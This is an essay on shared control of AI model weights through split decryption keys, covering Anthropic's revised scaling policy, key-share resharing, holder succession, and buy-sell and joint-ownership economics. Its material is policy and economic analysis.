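A company that sets its own rules can usually change them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model that reached certain dangerous capabilities needed stronger safeguards. If Anthropic could provide neither these nor equally good temporary measures, it would replace the deployed model with a less capable one. If it could not secure the weights, it would delete them. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

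The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The board could approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but did not need the trust's consent. Anthropic also warned in a footnote that it might lower its requirements if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and removed the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Second, governments had acted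 slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company alone might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the highest of its security levels as "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

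Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets out the argument about competition more fully. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now promises to delay only in limited circumstances, including two that involve models capable of largely automating AI research. If it had such a model, or was about to, and there was clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay until it could make a strong case for safety or no longer believed it had a significant lead. It would also delay if every competitor with such a model had strong safeguards that Anthropic did not yet match. It would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but Anthropic itself judges whether any of these conditions apply.

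In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Anyone who read the 2025 text closely could see from the amendment rule and the footnote that it did not, but people who relied on what employees told them had reason to feel misled.

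Anthropic's reasons may be sound, and an independent key holder might have accepted them, but the company would still have had to persuade someone other than its own board. In April 2026 Anthropic let the trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, which gives the trust better information. The trust still has only a right to be consulted when the policy changes.

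An earlier revision shows why the timing of an amendment matters. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders, and it began applying ASL-3 safeguards to its models the same month. The company said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from outside users getting past its guardrails. This may be right, but a second key holder could have asked why the standard had to change just as it was about to apply.

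An outsider holding a key would need to approve only the changes that loosen a safeguard. Anthropic revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and some of the changes were only clarifications, so these approvals would take little of the company's time. Someone would have to decide which changes loosen a safeguard, and it should not be the company. The Responsible Scaling Officer's power to interpret the policy raises the same problem, since a lenient reading can have the same effect as an amendment.

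### Replacing a key holder

Holders can become unavailable. Landeo and Spier describe a New York case, *Mizrahi v. Cohen*, in which a company's agreement named a rabbi to settle deadlocks, then a second rabbi, then anyone chosen by a particular rabbinical council. One of the owners later contended that the council did not exist. Alder and Birch should name several successors, confirm every year that each is still willing to serve, and give a court or professional body the power to appoint someone if none of them is willing.

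The contract should also define when a holder counts as unreachable, for instance after fourteen days of documented attempts to contact three named people. Alder should not be able to trigger this provision by writing to an old address. Until the successor takes over, the rules for silence after a missed deadline can apply.

If Birch goes bankrupt, its creditors will want to sell whatever it owns, and Alder might be the highest bidder for its key. Landeo and Spier note that under American law, a member of a limited liability company may sell its financial interest to an outsider, but the buyer gets no say in running the company unless the other members agree. Similarly, Birch's creditors could receive its share of the revenue while its key passed to the named successor. The same should happen if Alder, or an investor that controls Alder, buys Birch.

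It is harder to deal with a holder that still exists but has come under the other holder's influence, or that refuses everything for commercial reasons. Somebody has to be able to remove it, but they could also use that power against a holder that is doing its job. American courts have upheld agreements that let partners expel another partner without giving a cause. In *Bohatch v. Butler & Binion*, a 1998 case that Landeo and Spier cite, the Texas Supreme Court held that a firm may expel a partner to protect its internal relationships and its relationships with clients. The partner had told the firm's managers that she suspected a colleague of overbilling a client.

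If the contract has a similar clause, Alder and the evaluator could expel Birch the first time it objects to a launch. The contract should instead list the grounds for removal, such as an undisclosed payment, and have an arbitrator decide whether they apply. The remaining holders should not choose the replacement on their own. Unpublished weights can stay locked while the case is pending.

### Making new shares without rebuilding the key

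A new holder also needs a working share of the decryption key. The holders could restore the key and divide it again, but whoever did this would see the whole key. Resharing avoids that risk by creating new shares without restoring the key.

In the earlier example, the key was 5, all calculations were modulo 17, and any two of three shares restored the key. Alder's share was 8, Birch's was 11 and the evaluator's was 14. Now the evaluator has closed, and the companies want to give a share to a new evaluator.

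Alder and Birch could find the key by doubling Alder's share and subtracting Birch's, since 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. Instead, each company privately works out its own part of the sum. Alder's part is 16, and Birch's is −11, which is 6 modulo 17. The two parts add up to 22, which is 5 modulo 17.

Each company then hides its part in a new random line and sends every holder one value from it. Alder picks a slope of 4 and Birch a slope of 9. Every holder adds the two values it received, and the sum is its new share.

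| | Alder (x = 1) | Birch (x = 2) | New evaluator (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from Alder's line, 16 + 4x | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Value from Birch's line, 6 + 9x | 15 | 7 | 16 |
| New share | 1 | 14 | 10 |

The new shares lie on the line 5 + 13x, so any two of them still give 5. Nobody has seen the key during the change. Alder has learned only the value 15 about Birch's part, and that value would fit any part from 0 to 16. The holders could raise the threshold at the same time by using curves instead of lines. As with ordinary secret sharing, they need a way to check that nobody sends false values.

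An old share does not work with a new one. Alder's old 8 and the new evaluator's 10 give a key of 7, which does not decrypt the weights. But two old shares still give the correct key, 5. If the former evaluator kept its 14 and Birch kept its 11, they could decrypt the weights together without the new evaluator knowing.

Resharing therefore protects the weights only after the holders have destroyed enough old shares that the rest cannot restore the key. With n shares and a threshold of k, they must destroy at least n − k + 1, which is two in a 2-of-3 scheme and would be four in Forethought's six-of-nine arrangement. The companies cannot make a defunct evaluator erase its share, so both companies must erase theirs. Each has to trust that the other has done so, unless the shares have only ever existed inside tamper-resistant devices.

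The holders could also re-encrypt the weights under a new key, inside an enclave. The old shares would then decrypt only the old files. This helps if the holders can find and delete those files, but they may have encouraged everyone to keep backups.

Resharing can help even if the holders never change. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance each year of stealing each share. After ten years without resharing, the chance that the thief has at least two of three shares is about 35%. If the holders reshare every year and destroy the old shares, the thief has to steal two in the same year, and the chance over ten years falls to about 7%.

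Any two holders in a 2-of-3 scheme can carry out these steps without the third. Alder and Birch could use them to exclude an evaluator merely because they found it inconvenient. The contract therefore has to regulate resharing just as it regulates expulsion.

### Successors and derived models

Alder might leave the contract in force and replace the model instead. If Birch's key covers only one set of weights, Alder could train those weights for another week and claim the result is a different model.

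A contract can cover anything made from the original weights, including fine-tuned versions, compressed copies and models that combine these weights with others. It can also cover models trained on the original model's answers. Enclaves can enforce the terms that cover the weights and anything made from them, but a model trained on the answers could be running outside any enclave.

Requiring a new decision for every small update would be tedious, so Alder and Birch could borrow a test from Anthropic's 2025 policy. It required a full assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. This meant at least four times the effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

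The holders should compare each version with the last one they fully assessed. If each update increased effective compute by 20% and the holders compared it only with the version before, no update would reach the fourfold limit. Compared with the last fully assessed version, the eighth update would exceed the limit, with 4.3 times the effective compute. The six-month rule catches gradual changes that compute does not measure. Neither part of the test catches a small update that removes a safeguard, so a separate clause should require consent for that.

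A successor that Alder trains from scratch is a harder case, because it contains none of the old weights but may rely on methods and data that Birch helped pay for. Extending Birch's key to every future model would give Birch a permanent veto over Alder's business, but if the key covers no future models, the arrangement lasts only until Alder's next training run, perhaps less than a year away. The companies could agree that the key covers any model Alder trains within three years that exceeds a stated level of danger, whoever paid for it. After that, Birch would have to rely on the law or a new contract.

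### Put options, call options and custodians

Sometimes the holders would rather separate, so the terms for leaving matter as much as the rules for making decisions. If Alder can end the contract on thirty days' notice and keep the model, Birch's veto can delay Alder by only thirty days.

Joint ventures often give partners put options, which let a partner sell its share to the other at an agreed price or by an agreed formula, and call options, which let it buy the other's share. A put would help Birch leave a project it considers unsafe, though the project would then continue without it. A call can let Alder pay to remove Birch's veto. If Alder can buy Birch's half for 60 and expects to gain 100 from a release that Birch refuses to approve, it will use the option. The contract could suspend call options during a safety dispute, or let them transfer a partner's financial stake but not its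 key.

In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, the Court of Chancery can also appoint a custodian for a corporation if a division among the directors threatens it with irreparable injury and the shareholders cannot end the division. The custodian normally keeps the business running, but the court can have the custodian sell the company. In 2015 a Delaware judge decided to do this with TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose two founders were deadlocked. The state's supreme court upheld the decision in 2017, and one founder eventually bought out the other.

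A court can dissolve a limited liability company when its two owners are deadlocked. Landeo and Spier describe a case in which Matt Haley and Greg Talcott each owned half of a company that held the land under their restaurant in Delaware, and every decision required both of them to agree. After Talcott fired Haley from the restaurant, neither could change anything about the company. Their agreement contained an exit procedure, but it would have left Haley personally liable for a $720,000 loan. The judge found the procedure inadequate for that reason, dissolved the company and ordered a sale of the property, at which either man could bid.

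Birch could be in Haley's position if it gave up its key but stayed liable for harm the model caused later. The exit terms should release Birch from liability for Alder's later decisions, but not for decisions Birch approved.

### Naming a price for half the model

A buy-sell clause, also called a shotgun clause, lets one owner name a price for a half share. The other must then buy the first owner's half or sell their own at that price. This is like dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose.

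Suppose Alder and Birch each own half of a model that is worth $100 million to Alder and $160 million to Birch. Alder names a price of $65 million for a half. If Birch sells, it receives $65 million. If it buys, it pays $65 million and owns a model worth $160 million to it, a net $95 million, so it buys. Alder gains $15 million because its half was worth $50 million to it, and Birch gains $15 million because the half it bought is worth $80 million to it.

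Alder took a risk by naming 65. Suppose it knew only that a half was worth between 50 and 110 to Birch, with every value equally likely. If it names a price p in that range, Birch buys with probability (110 − p)/60, and Alder gains p − 50. Birch sells with probability (p − 50)/60, and Alder loses p − 50, because it pays p for something worth 50 to it. Its expected gain is

(p − 50) × (160 − 2p) / 60

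This is highest, at 7.5, when the price is 65. But a quarter of the time a half is worth less than 65 to Birch, so Birch sells and the model goes to Alder even though it is worth more to Birch. Landeo and Spier cite 1992 work by the economist Preston McAfee showing that buy-sell clauses can be inefficient in this way and tend to favour the owner who receives the offer. According to later research they cite, the problem is smaller if the owners first bid to decide who names the price.

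Alder could gain the advantage if it knew more about Birch. If Alder knew that a half was worth exactly 80 to Birch, it could name a price just below 80 and take almost the whole joint gain of 30. If it also knew that Birch could not raise more than 30, it could instead name 35. Birch could not afford to buy at that price, so it would have to sell its half for 35, even though it values a half at 80.

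Landeo and Spier tested a different case in the laboratory. The business was worth the same to both owners, but only one knew how much. Outcomes were unfair when the uninformed owner had to name the price, but when the informed owner had to name it, the price revealed the true value and the owners ended up with fair shares. Landeo and Spier conclude that courts should use buy-sell offers more, because a judge can see who is better informed and order that owner to name the price. For an AI model, the better-informed owner would usually be the company that trained and runs it.

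New York Business Divorce's *Interview With Professors Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier on Shotguns and Deadlocks* (2013) mentions *Fulk*, a case in which the Delaware Court of Chancery ordered one of a company's two owners to make such an offer. Owners seldom seem to do so voluntarily. New York Business Divorce notes that many agreements contain buy-sell clauses but that there is little evidence that owners use them often. In an earlier experiment that Landeo and Spier describe, owners who had the choice preferred to make an ordinary offer to buy or sell, and some negotiations failed as a result.

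The owners could also hold an auction among themselves. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) considers partners who each know only their own valuation of a shared asset, with valuations drawn independently from the same probability distribution. It finds that a suitable bidding procedure can always give the asset to the partner who values it most, as long as no partner's share is too large. The paper contrasts this with Myerson and Satterthwaite's earlier result that no procedure can guarantee such an outcome when one party owns the whole asset.

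A sole owner knows it will be the seller, so it exaggerates the asset's value, while the buyer understates it. An equal partner may buy or sell, so it has less to gain from misstating the value. Suppose Alder and Birch submit sealed bids of 100 and 160 for the whole model, and the higher bidder pays the other half the average of the two bids. Birch wins and pays Alder 65. If both companies adjust their bids by the same rule, the one with the higher valuation still wins.

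An AI partnership may not fit these assumptions. Both companies' valuations depend on the same customers and competitors, so each would learn something from the other's bid. Landeo and Spier cite research that found partnerships harder to dissolve efficiently in such cases. The shares may also be very unequal if one company paid for most of the training.

### Why mutual vetoes discourage investment

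The prospect of a dispute can do harm even if the holders never separate. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, give the example of a chef on a luxury yacht. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a rich customer. The parties cannot write a detailed contract beforehand, so they bargain over the gain after the chef has paid for the training. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the customer to agree. A three-way split gives him 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, a two-way split gives the chef 120, so the training is worthwhile.

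In another version, the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, and neither part is useful without the other. Giving the chef both parts would strengthen his and the customer's incentives to invest without weakening the skipper's. Hart and Moore conclude that assets which are only useful together should have one owner.

Suppose Alder and Birch each hold one of two keys to a model, and neither key is useful without the other. Alder could spend 60 on better safeguards that would make the model worth 100 more. Once the work is done, Birch can refuse to approve the new version unless it gets half the gain. Alder would get only 50 for the 60 it spent, so it does not do the work.

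In *Two Remarks on the Property-Rights Literature*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) accept that plain joint ownership leaves each partner only half of what its investment adds, but argue that options can improve on this. They propose that the partners own the asset jointly and that one of them, chosen at random, may sell its share to the other at a price fixed in advance. The price makes selling attractive only if the other partner has invested too little. Without payments to outsiders, each partner can keep up to three-quarters of the value it adds. Alder would then keep 75 of the 100 and do the work. If a partner who buys the other out must also pay a large enough tax to the public, both have the full incentive to invest. Maskin and Tirole admit that such taxes are rare in practice.

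Hart says in a later work, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, that it is sometimes more efficient to give one owner all the remaining control rights and sometimes more efficient to divide them among several owners. These theories count any increase in an asset's value to its owners as a benefit, but the public may gain if a dual-key arrangement discourages spending on dangerous capabilities. Discouraging spending on safeguards is harmful, and the companies can reduce that harm by agreeing in advance to share the cost of safety work.

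### When the asset is a set of weights

A company that sells its half of a model may still have a copy of the weights. If Birch pays Alder 65 for Alder's half, it is mainly paying for a promise that Alder will stop using them. Since Alder cannot prove that it has deleted every copy, Birch could hold back part of the price, say 30 of the 65, for two years and keep that money if a copy turns up. After two years the model may have lost most of its commercial value, though it could still be dangerous.

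The buy-sell price also leaves out harm to the public. Suppose the model is worth 160 to Birch, which would sell it with few safeguards and cause 90 in harm to the public. Alder would run it more carefully, earning 100 and causing 10 in harm. Society would gain 90 if Alder had the model and 70 if Birch did, but Birch wins both the buy-sell procedure and the auction. A careless owner can often outbid a careful one because it does not pay for the harm it causes.

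A buyout also leaves one company in control of the model. To keep a second check, the departing holder should sell its financial share to the other company but pass its key to an independent successor.

| Way of ending the arrangement | Who can use the model afterwards | Can the parties reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| One company buys the other out, and the seller deletes its copies | The buyer | Yes, if the buyer agrees to share control again |
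| Both transfer the weights to a custodian | The custodian, within its instructions | Yes |
| The holders destroy enough key shares | Nobody, unless a readable copy or spare shares exist | No |
| Each company takes a copy | Either company alone | Only while both can account for every copy |

A buyout suits a model that would do little harm in the hands of either company. The buyer can keep serving customers, and if the seller has secretly kept a copy, the damage is mostly commercial.

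A custodian is more suitable when customers depend on the model but neither company trusts the other to run it. The companies could allow it to maintain the hosted service and repair faults, but not to train the model further or publish the weights. They should pay several years' costs in advance, or the custodian will depend on whichever of them keeps paying. A single custodian that could read the weights would also be an attractive target for thieves and governments. To reduce this risk, it could run the model in an enclave and hold only one share of the key, with institutions in different countries holding the other shares.

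The holders can freeze a model by destroying key shares. Each share is only a few dozen bytes, so this is easier than finding every copy of a terabyte file. They also have to shut down any enclave that still has the key in memory. The number of shares they must destroy is again n − k + 1. In a 2-of-2 scheme that is one share, so either company could destroy the model for both, or threaten to. In a 2-of-3 scheme, two holders would have to act. If the freeze works, it is permanent, and researchers would lose a model they might want to study later. If the holders are unsure, they could seal the shares with separate custodians for five years before deciding whether to destroy them.

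Giving each company its own copy is the easiest solution when both want to use the model, and neither has to pay the other. But either company could then publish the weights without the other's consent, which raises the chance of a wrong release from 4% to 36% in the earlier example. A contract could still require both companies to consent, but no technical control would enforce it. If a copy later appeared online, each company could blame the other. A slightly different mark in each copy would help identify the source, though fine-tuning might erase it.
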